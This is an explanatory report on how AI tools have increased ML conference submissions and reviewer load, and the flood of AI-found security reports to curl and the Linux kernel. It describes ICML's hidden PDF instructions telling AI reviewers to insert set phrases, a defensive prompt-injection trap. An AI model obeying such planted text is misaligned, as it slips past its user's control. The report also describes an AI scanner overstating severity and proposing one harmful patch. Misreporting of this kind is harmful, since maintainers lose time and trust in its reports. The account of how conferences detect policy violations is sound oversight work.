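Machine learning was growing quickly before AI could help anyone write a paper, and ICLR's programme chairs attribute much of the increase in submissions to that growth. ICML's totals help to separate the field's growth from the effect of AI, though only roughly. The conference received 5,630 papers in 2022, 6,538 in 2023 and 9,473 in 2024, according to a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, which also quotes the official email giving 12,107 for 2025. Submissions grew by 45% in 2024, 28% in 2025 and 104% in 2026. If they had grown by 28% to 45% in 2026, ICML would have received 15,500 to 17,500 papers, 7,000 to 9,000 fewer than it actually received.

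AI probably accounts for much of this excess, but other things changed as well. The count for 2025 leaves out papers that ICML rejected without review, which slightly exaggerates the jump. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that ICML also let authors publish accepted papers without travelling to the 2026 conference. This made submitting cheaper for anyone who could not afford the trip. Resubmissions also add to the count. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers in its 2026 round and authors withdrew another 5,042, and many of these will have gone on to the next conference. A paper submitted to three conferences counts as three submissions and needs about twelve reviews.

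The estimate could also be too low, because researchers had been using chatbots since the end of 2022, and the growth rates for 2024 and 2025 already include any effect of that use. AI also drew new people into the field, as well as speeding up those already there. A student who takes up machine learning because it is booming adds papers even without using a chatbot.

About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR's chairs say much of the recent rise in submissions at other conferences has come from such papers, though they give no figure for earlier years. ICLR rejected a quarter of its papers from this group without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. (A quarter would be nearly 1,000 papers, but ICLR reported 779 such rejections for the whole conference, so its two posts must count submissions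 differently.) Some of these papers were excellent. Others, in the chairs' words, were "paper-shaped objects", generated for people who could not understand or verify the main claims.

### More papers per author

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is a broader study of individual scientists across many fields. It uses 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover mathematics, the natural sciences, computing, the social sciences and law.

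Few authors say whether they used AI, so the team inferred it from the wording of their abstracts. The team had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was close enough to the rewrites, and dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of their first such abstract. They then compared each adopter's output before and after that month with that of similar authors who showed no sign of adopting AI. They left out the core AI fields so that the boom there would not distort the result.

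Adopters then posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with increases between 43.0% on arXiv and 89.3% on bioRxiv. The gains ranged from 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that AI mainly reduced the work of writing in English, and it means part of the extra load on reviewers is good research by people whom language had held back.

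Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase. Adopters may be more ambitious than other researchers, or may start using AI just as they finish a batch of projects. The method also tends to make adoption coincide with productive spells, because an author can only be counted as adopting AI in a month when they post a paper, and someone who posts more papers has more chances to trigger the detector. The researchers varied the detector and its threshold and found a positive association each time, but these checks can't fully remove that problem.

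Even at face value, a 36% increase in output per adopter is too small to explain the doubling of submissions to ICML. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers. If a fifth of authors adopt AI and each writes 36% more, the total grows by about 7%. If every author adopts it, the total grows by 36%, but only once. Either the tools of 2025 and 2026 raised output far more than GPT-3.5 did, as Kusumegi and colleagues expected later models to do, or much of ICML's growth came from newcomers and resubmissions.

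*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026) examines the language, topic diversity and organisation of about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Despite its title, it accepts that scientists who use AI produce more. Even if science stays much the same in substance, reviewers have more to read when the number of papers rises.

### When polish stopped being a good sign

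Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing is still a sign of a good paper. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. As a stand-in for quality, they recorded whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to get published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The team found the same reversal when it measured promotional language instead, and again in 7,243 submissions to ICLR's 2024 conference, where it used reviewers' scores in place of publication. An editor who still took complex writing as a sign of careful research would therefore have favoured the weaker of the AI-assisted papers.

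Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak work. But reviewers may instead have learned to recognise and dislike a chatbot's style, which would also explain why they scored heavily AI-written papers lower, even if the research was equally good. Either way, complex language is no longer a reliable sign of good work, and the researchers worry that editors will rely on the author's name and university instead. That would take away much of the benefit the tools had given scientists outside famous institutions.

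The study found that adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were about four and a half months younger on average and had slightly fewer citations. These figures cover only references to works that exist. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the team was studying invented references separately.

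### Invented references

A chatbot asked for supporting literature may cite an article that doesn't exist, giving it a plausible title and attributing it to real scientists and a real journal. This is one of the few faults in an AI-written paper that software can look for. In its 2026 round, ICLR used a program that extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program found many submissions with at least one reference that pointed to a non-existent document or had grossly wrong details.

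The program also raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair checked each flagged reference, and then the programme chairs checked them all again by hand, so at least three people looked at every affected paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and let authors appeal. It did not report how many papers it rejected for this reason, but it rejected 779 without review for all reasons combined, so the share was at most 4% of submissions.

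Ordinary reviewing seems to miss invented references. According to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, reported in December 2025 more than 50 hallucinations in ICLR submissions that several reviewers had overlooked. This is not surprising, because a reviewer who knows the field reads the argument and rarely looks up forty references. Inventing a reference takes an author almost no time, but acting on one safely took three people, even with software doing the search.

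### Reviewers with the same tools

Conference reviewers can paste a paper into a chatbot and have a review in a minute. They are often required to review papers they did not choose, and they will never deal with the consequences of a careless verdict. Open source maintainers gain nothing by pretending to review a pull request, because they have to maintain the code they merge.

About 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, according to AI CERTs, which would be about 16,000 reviews. Estimates like this depend on detectors. Pangram, a leading detector, splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, according to NeurIPS. A window counts as AI-generated if that probability exceeds 75%, and the document's score is the percentage of such windows. A paper has dozens of windows, but a short review may fit into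 one, so a "fully AI-generated" result can depend on a single window.

Audits by Pangram and by outsiders put its detector's false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at most about 76 of ICLR's 76,139 reviews, which hardly affects the estimate. Reviews that a person wrote and an AI then polished are harder to classify. Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often classed such reviews as AI-written. The 21% may therefore be a fair estimate of how much text came from a chatbot but overstate how many reviewers let a chatbot judge the paper.

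ICLR allowed people to use AI but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. In November 2025, after complaints from authors, ICLR announced that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality, like extreme brevity, and ICLR drops reviewers from its pool if they collect several such marks. This avoids punishing reviewers for polished English, but each flag gives area chairs more to read.

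### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML banned all use of AI in reviewing in 2025, then offered two policies for 2026. The conservative policy kept the ban, while the permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review. Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29.4% of papers. Reviewers also stated a preference, and ICML did not assign the conservative policy to anyone who had asked for the permissive one. In its *LLM Policy*, ICML warned that it could reject the submissions of reviewers who broke their assigned policy.

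To catch violations, the organisers set a trap instead of using a detector, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe:

1. For each paper, a program picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. There are about 14 billion possible pairs.
2. It hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI system to include both phrases in its review.
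3. The organisers searched each review for the two phrases belonging to its paper, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only mentioning the trick.

A general detector checks whether text reads as machine-written, so it can wrongly flag a person who writes that way, but hardly anyone would write two particular phrases from this list by accident. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review by a reviewer under the conservative policy. However, the trap misses many AI-written reviews. Most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, reviewers could rewrite the output, and the method was publicly known for almost the entire reviewing period.

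ICML found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which 506 reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. Each paper has to nominate one of its authors to review other people's work, and ICML also rejected 497 papers whose nominated reviewer had broken the agreement, which penalized their co-authors too. Area chairs had to find new reviewers for the papers that had lost a review.

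Many more reviewers broke the rule than the trap caught. Based on the preferences that Kim and colleagues report, about 3,200 to 11,600 reviewers worked under the conservative policy, so the 506 caught were between 4% and 16% of them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of conservative-policy reviewers admitted using AI, and 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it prohibited. Fewer than one in ten of the conference's reviewers and chairs responded, and rule-breakers may have been less likely to do so. Respondents often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

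### What the ban changed

ICML assigned the two policies at random for some papers and reviewers, so Kim and colleagues could measure their effects. They found hardly any effect on the outcome. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32, and reviewers were about equally confident. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because they were longer.

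Some reviewers ignored the ban, so the comparison understates the effect of AI use itself. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers used AI under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the conservative one, a difference of 69 points. Dividing the half-point difference in acceptance by 0.69 gives about 0.7 points, which is still very small. The average could hide gains for some papers and losses for others. The experiment also compared a ban with limited help, so it can't show what would happen if AI wrote every review.

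Reviewers who had used AI reported that it saved them time and improved their reviews. If that is right, limited AI use adds some review capacity without shifting decisions. Human reviewing alone also sets a fairly low standard. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately planted error. In another experiment, at ICLR in 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received automated comments on their drafts revised them, and the revised reviews were more informative.

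An AI model that gives the verdict on papers should at least score them consistently. Voss reports a University of Auckland experiment in which AI models reviewed ICLR papers repeatedly, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model tested, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, since a model that gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time would pass it for only about 54% of papers. However, a model could pass by giving a paper the same wrong score ten times.

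### AI-written papers as a cost to reviewers

NeurIPS set a stricter rule than ICLR for its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. It required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The track's chairs conceded that a careful author might have checked every generated line, but reviewers can't see that from the text. Submitting a paper with AI-generated text therefore "externalises the cost of verifying that work".

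Pangram flagged every window of text in 28.2% of the track's submissions, up from 8.2% in 2025. In NeurIPS's datasets track, the share of sampled papers with at least half their windows flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7% over the same year. AI writing had become common even where few papers were written entirely by AI.

The chairs tested the detector, Pangram, before they relied on it. It flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2%. They also had an AI model edit or write passages in twelve ways, based on ten human-written papers. Pangram passed the permitted kinds of editing and flagged the forbidden kinds. Because a large window of text can hide a few human sentences, the chairs repeated the main analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least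 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, without a normal right of appeal. Of these, 77 had scored at least 90% with the smaller windows. The others had lower scores plus another suspicious sign, such as several solo papers by one author or a declaration that nobody had used AI. Another 123 authors or teams had until 15 June to produce a version history showing that they had developed the content before AI edited it. This requires proof from the people who know how the paper was written. NeurIPS also rejected papers for how they were written, and some of those may have contained good arguments.

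### Limits on authors

arXiv doesn't review papers, but its volunteer moderators screen them. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). arXiv described this as firmer enforcement of an existing rule, as 404 Media reports, and blamed AI for making papers without new results "fast and easy to write". Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, said, "We don't have the moderator resources to examine these submissions", in a statement that MEXC reproduces.

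The rule reduces the moderators' work by leaving the decision to journals and conferences, whose reviewers were already overloaded. It may have pushed some position papers towards venues such as the NeurIPS track. Researchers who want to share a good survey quickly now have to wait for peer review, which can take months.

Conferences have increasingly required authors to review. At ICML in 2026, authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer from their own team for each paper, and anyone with four or more papers had to review or help to organise. If each paper needs n reviews, a share u of papers comes from teams with nobody qualified, and every other paper supplies one reviewer, each reviewer has to write n/(1 − u) reviews. With four reviews per paper, that is five reviews each at ICLR's 20% share of such papers, and it would be eight if the share reached half. Compulsory reviewing therefore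 keeps pace with growth in submissions from experienced researchers but not from newcomers.

It also makes people review who would rather not, which makes a chatbot more tempting. Of the 506 reviewers caught using AI at ICML, 398 were reviewing because their own submission had to supply a reviewer. Penalties have become harsher. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected papers in 11 cases of gross negligence by a reviewer. The next year, ICML rejected 497 papers for reviewers' AI use alone.

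ICLR also capped submissions for its 2027 conference. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that lacks a qualified reviewer among its authors. If people exceed a limit, ICLR rejects their surplus papers at random until everyone complies, which gives authors a reason to choose their best work themselves. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the cap of 20 the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR's chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they feared that a stricter limit would hurt students whose supervisors add their own names to every paper.

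The limit on newcomers affects more papers. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer in 2026 had authors with more than one such paper. These made up 8% of all submissions, but the rule would have removed fewer because each author may keep one. Submissions still roughly tripled. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the caps, but the caps don't stop thousands of people from sending one paper each, and GitHub's limit would likewise not have stopped most people who sent slop pull requests. Newcomers can also get around the rule by adding an established researcher as an author in name only, and ICLR has asked people to report such offers.

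ICML required authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, to deter what Agarwal and colleagues call "thinly sliced contributions", many papers with small variations on one theme. It could reject every paper by every author involved in a violation, including a group leader who had not known about it. The previous autumn, some authors had submitted several slightly reworded versions of one paper to ICLR, duplication that a reviewer who sees only one version cannot notice.

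*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal in the same field that receives papers all year round, introduced annual quotas per author in June 2026. In September, Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, described inviting authors to discuss ten papers that were heading for rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editors had already judged these papers to be poor, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general. A conversation is a better test than the written questions that curl's reporters passed to chatbots, but it requires an appointment with the editor for every paper.

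### Checking before and alongside the reviewers

Since July 2026, every submission to TMLR has also received one AI-generated review, limited to whether the paper's claims are sound. People still write the other reviews. This division follows a distinction ICLR's chairs draw between correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check, and significance, which depends on a community's taste.

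Authors can run such checks themselves, using their own time. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives them private comments on a draft, and ICLR offered it for a week before the submission deadline for its 2027 conference (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). In a survey of ICML authors who had tried the tool, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experiments said they had run new ones because of it. These figures cover only authors who chose to respond, and nobody has reported whether their papers then took less time to review.

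The tool can improve a paper's proofs and experiments, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers, and it may encourage some authors to submit work they would otherwise have abandoned. An author who repairs a proof before submitting saves the reviewers from finding the gap, but the paper still needs its four reviews. ICLR's chairs also complain that AI systems show poor taste in research questions even when their results are correct.

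## Correct reports and duplicates, March to November 2026

Correct but unimportant results take up reviewers' time in software as well as in research. The curl team ended its bounty in January 2026 to stop false reports, and these almost disappeared within a few months. But the team's workload kept growing, and by spring reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Most described real faults, though some of these faults had already been reported by someone else.

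### curl after the bounty

At first, ending the rewards seemed to help. In *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were coming in, though some AI slop had already reached the team's new inbox on GitHub. He complained that GitHub emailed the full text of every report, which could leak an unfixed flaw, and that the team couldn't publish rejected reports or discuss a case without the reporter seeing. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

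Reports then became more frequent and much better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by late April slop was no longer a problem and the team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024. On one public holiday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier (*Daniel's week*, 18 May 2026). Later that month, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the average at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

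Stenberg thinks the reports improved mainly because the tools did. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him as saying that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the improvement, and that many projects outside HackerOne had seen the same change. When he asked on Mastodon, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, recognised the trend. He calls this poll unscientific, and people who had noticed no change had little reason to answer. But curl's change of rules can't explain the same trend in so many other projects.

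### Where false reports kept coming

Some organisations still received many false reports. In early October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which it considered invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

Elastic's bug bounty received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents* (2026). Elastic's analysts spent most of their triage time on reports they closed as informative or not applicable. At the company's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, triaging all six months' reports would take 695 to 1,390 hours.

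Submissions across HackerOne's whole platform grew by 76% in a year to a record in March 2026, but the share of findings that proved exploitable hardly changed, at about 25%, according to HackerOne (2026). The company published these figures to launch a product for validating reports, so it had a reason to stress the surge.

Google and Elastic offered rewards but curl did not, so ending its bounty may have kept careless senders away while better tools improved the reports from everyone else. The two changes came within weeks of each other, so their effects can't be separated in curl's figures. Companies with many products may also attract more mistaken reports, since Elastic finds that many of the "vulnerabilities" people send it are features working as intended.

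### What a correct report sets in motion

The team can close a false report once someone has disproved it. If the report is correct, the team still has to work out the severity, the patch and the advisory with the reporter, and find out which version of curl introduced the fault. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

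If better reports take six hours each on average instead of three, and curl receives twice as many reports as in 2025, it would spend about 2,170 hours a year on 362 reports, compared with 540 hours on 181 reports in 2025. At a valid rate of 15%, it would confirm 54 vulnerabilities a year instead of nine. The team would spend less review time per vulnerability than in 2025, but four times as many hours in total.

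Most correct reports don't describe a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described what the team calls "just a bug". With confirmed vulnerabilities included, nearly 60% of the reports pointed to something worth fixing.

Even an expert can find it hard to tell a bug from a vulnerability. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026). Some reports turned out to describe only unclear documentation.

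AI tools save the team some work because they often produce a good reproducer. This used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to prepare, but now takes "just a prompt or two" (Stenberg 2026, *ignore the slop*). But the same reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Stenberg asks reporters to write the first paragraph in their own words, partly to test whether they understand the flaw.

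Publishing a fix also brings in more reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that when curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately give the fixes to their AI tools and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair.

Handling security reports left less time for other work. In *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026, Stenberg said he had felt obliged to apologise to curl's mailing list because the reports had kept him from reviewing pending pull requests. Contributors who had never sent a vulnerability report were therefore waiting longer for reviews.

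### Why curl can't ignore them

Opponents of AI often advised Stenberg to ignore anything made with it. He replied that ignoring a real flaw because someone found it with AI does not make users safer. The project has no legal duty to fix flaws, but it has a reputation to protect, and some maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases.

curl can't quietly drop minor flaws either. The project issues its own entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but reporters can appeal, and if curl refuses an entry for a real vulnerability, someone else will issue it. The team can still refuse claims that hurt no user, and Stenberg intends to do so more often. Many new reports describe combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

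On 15 September, a report arrived that justified reading all the others. Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open source projects for vulnerabilities, and found one of the worst flaws in curl for years. Stenberg describes an attack on someone who uploads a file to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that can carry several transfers on one connection:

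1. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer.
2. curl ends the transfer and releases its memory, but mistakenly keeps a pointer, a record of where that memory was.
3. As curl shuts down, it follows the pointer and stores new data from the server in the same memory.
4. curl then runs code at an address stored there, which the server has been able to change.

An attacker would need an upload of about the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system to run their own code, so a crash is much more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high, the second most serious of its four levels. The last flaw with that rating was from October 2023. The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six and published the fix on 14 October, together with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

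In a valid rate, this report counts the same as one about a flaw that almost nobody could trigger. If the team had decided in the summer to reject everything that looked AI-written, its valid rate would not have shown what it was missing.

### The same bug from different people

Willy Tarreau, a long-standing Linux kernel maintainer, described the growth in reports to the kernel's private security mailing list in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). The table compares his figures with curl's, converted to reports per week.

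| | About 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 1.7 | 3.5 | More than 7 |
| Linux kernel security list | 2 to 3 | About 10 | 35 to 70 |

Tarreau put the latest kernel figure at five to ten reports a day. He attributed the first increase to AI slop, but by 2026 most reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began seeing duplicates every day, with two people using similar tools reporting the same bug.

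A made-up example shows how better tools produce more duplicates. Suppose ten people search a program that has 50 flaws AI tools can find. With a weak tool, each person finds one flaw at random, and their ten reports cover about nine different flaws. With a tool that finds a fifth of the flaws at random, each person reports ten, and the 100 reports cover about 45. The team has ten times as many reports to read but learns of only five times as many flaws, and more than half of the reports are duplicates. Real searches probably overlap more, because people using the same few AI models don't find flaws at random.

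People can check a public bug tracker to see whether a bug has already been reported. Private reporting hides flaws from other reporters as well as from attackers, so only the receiving team can spot a duplicate. On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, called Linux's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that a bug had been fixed weeks earlier (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*, 2026).

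No bounty platform appears to have published a duplicate rate, and HackerOne's figures don't separate duplicates from other reports. The nearest thing to a measurement is in *Documentation*, a message of 8 May in which Tarreau (2026) counted about one duplicate a day over one week, with some bugs reported three times. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, 10 to 20% were duplicates. His count may leave out reports of bugs that the maintainers had already fixed.

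The security vendor ROI AI (2026) disputed the complaints in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. It wrote that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence, because if one report in ten is a duplicate, a dozen in a row would all be new about 28% of the time. ROI AI also argued that duplicates help a team decide what to fix first. This argument is stronger, because an attacker can probably find a flaw that two people have found independently.

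### The kernel's new rules

The Linux kernel's maintainers responded to duplicates more radically, by requiring anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public. They explain in *Security bugs*, part of the kernel's documentation, that several researchers keep finding such bugs at once, often on the same day. The private list is now for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

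The rules also give the sender more of the work:

- Every report must identify an exact version of the kernel, describe the problem and the conditions that cause it, and come with a reproducer.
- People who use AI should write a short, plain-text report that begins with a clear summary, and leave out speculation about what an attacker might do.
- They should test both the reproducer and a proposed fix before writing to anyone.
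- They must not publish the reproducer, but can mention that they have one, and maintainers may ask for it privately.

Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these standards. Torvalds likewise told people to create a patch and "add some real value" beyond what the AI had done. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, already finds bugs with his own AI machine, writes the fixes and submits them publicly under his own name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

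The rules depend on reporters being honest about using AI, as disclosure rules for pull requests do. A reporter who hides it can still write to the private list. But reporters now have less reason to use that list, and many may not need to read the rules themselves. Tarreau noticed that AI tools seemed to be reading the documentation, which should make their reports easier to handle.

Joshua Peisach objected on the mailing list that a bug anyone could find is different from one somebody has announced, because perhaps a few people know of it before the announcement and everyone does afterwards. Tarreau answered that he had asked an AI model on his own computer to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code, and that without any hint it had found one that others had recently published. He thought criminals might already have been using such bugs for weeks or months.

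The experiment shows that bugs are easy to rediscover, but not that any particular attacker has rediscovered one. Tarreau therefore relies on keeping reproducers private to slow the least skilled attackers. This protection may not last, since AI tools can now write reproducers with little help, and a clear public description of a bug gives them a good start.

### 45 findings in one email

In late October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in Anthropic's OSS Scanner. On 5 November the team received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Each came with a report and a reproducer, and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg filed them as public issues over several days to avoid swamping his colleagues.

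| The team's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Backwards | 1 | 2% |

The backwards finding described correct code as faulty. Its suggested change would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

The email claimed that the scanner's 45 findings were vulnerabilities. Five of them (11%) were, and 41 (91%), including those five, identified a real problem in the code. The first figure is below curl's usual rate for 2026, and the second is far above it. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

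The label matters because maintainers have to look at a claimed vulnerability sooner than an ordinary bug. They "worked fiercely" to give all 45 claimed vulnerabilities a first verdict within days. The same email listed 23 findings as ordinary bugs, and nearly two weeks later the team had not yet analysed any of them. The 36 mislabelled bugs could have waited too if the scanner had put them on that list.

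The 11% also depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability, and a project's valid rate can change when its standard does, even if the reports stay the same. The team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some findings that it called bugs in November might have counted as vulnerabilities in April.

The 91% is a large improvement on earlier scans, though the comparison is loose because those scans used different tools and listed potential issues. In 2025 the team worked through 809 possible problems from the tools ZeroPath and Aisle and confirmed about 15%, according to *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025. In June 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in a collaboration with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. As of *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability.

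Even accurate findings took a lot of work. Some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. By 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still open. Users had never run into most of these problems, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Pauses and new prices

In spring 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped accepting submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for helping to fix them. HackerOne, which runs it, said AI had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* points out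 that HackerOne didn't make clear whether the problem was careless reports or too many good ones.

HackerOne's own platform figures suggest that good reports were at least part of it. If the number of real flaws rose by 76% and the number of fixes by 19%, a group of companies that used to find and fix 100 flaws in a given period would now find 176 and fix 119, leaving 57 more in the backlog. (HackerOne says only that remediation improved by 19%, which could also mean that fixes came faster.)

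Node.js, which had taken part since 2016, could no longer offer rewards because it had no budget of its own for them. Its team still accepts and triages reports through HackerOne, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The pause therefore ended payments to researchers without providing any money for the review of their reports.

Google changed its terms several times. In March it began requiring stronger proof for its open source bounty, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs by feeding them unexpected input. The statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) is a request for better evidence, although the article describes the change as a refusal of AI-generated reports. The October pause suggests that requiring stronger proof didn't solve the problem.

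In May, Google cut rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, raised some for Android, and gave priority on Android to kinds of flaw that AI tools find harder to spot, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It also came to prefer short reports containing only a reproducer and whatever else its staff need to check the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

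On 13 October Google reversed some of the Chrome cuts. It quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). The new rewards favour complex, high-impact flaws, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*. Paying more for difficult discoveries makes sense when easy ones take almost no effort, but the rewards will need to be revised often if AI tools keep improving.

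curl had no prices left to adjust, so its maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. Within days they felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing pull requests and improving neglected code. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no incident during the pause, but admitted that nobody could yet tell whether attackers had gained from it. He also expected a queue of saved-up reports in August, with more duplicates than usual. Had Tong found the HTTP/2 flaw on 1 July, her report would have had to wait a month or reach the team some other way.

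### Minor flaws in public

On 26 October, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues. Only reports of high and critical flaws remain private. The change affects nearly all reports, since the team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below high. Reporters who aren't sure can still start on HackerOne.

A maintainer marks each public report as awaiting assessment, and anyone can comment on it. The team then gives it a severity or classes it as an ordinary bug, and merges a fix openly. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes that more people will share the work and that outsiders will find the gaps in a fix before curl releases it. His account of the 45 findings suggests that this had not yet happened on a large scale. Curl's own maintainers reached the first verdicts, and he ended the account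 by asking readers to help.

This puts curl's users at risk, because the fix for a minor flaw becomes visible in the project's code straight away, but the advisory and the catalogue entry appear only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later. An attacker who watches the project can learn about the flaw before most users do. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers get "a slightly longer window of opportunity" and sees no way to avoid it. He considers the risk acceptable because the flaws are minor and reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity.

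### Whether attackers get there first

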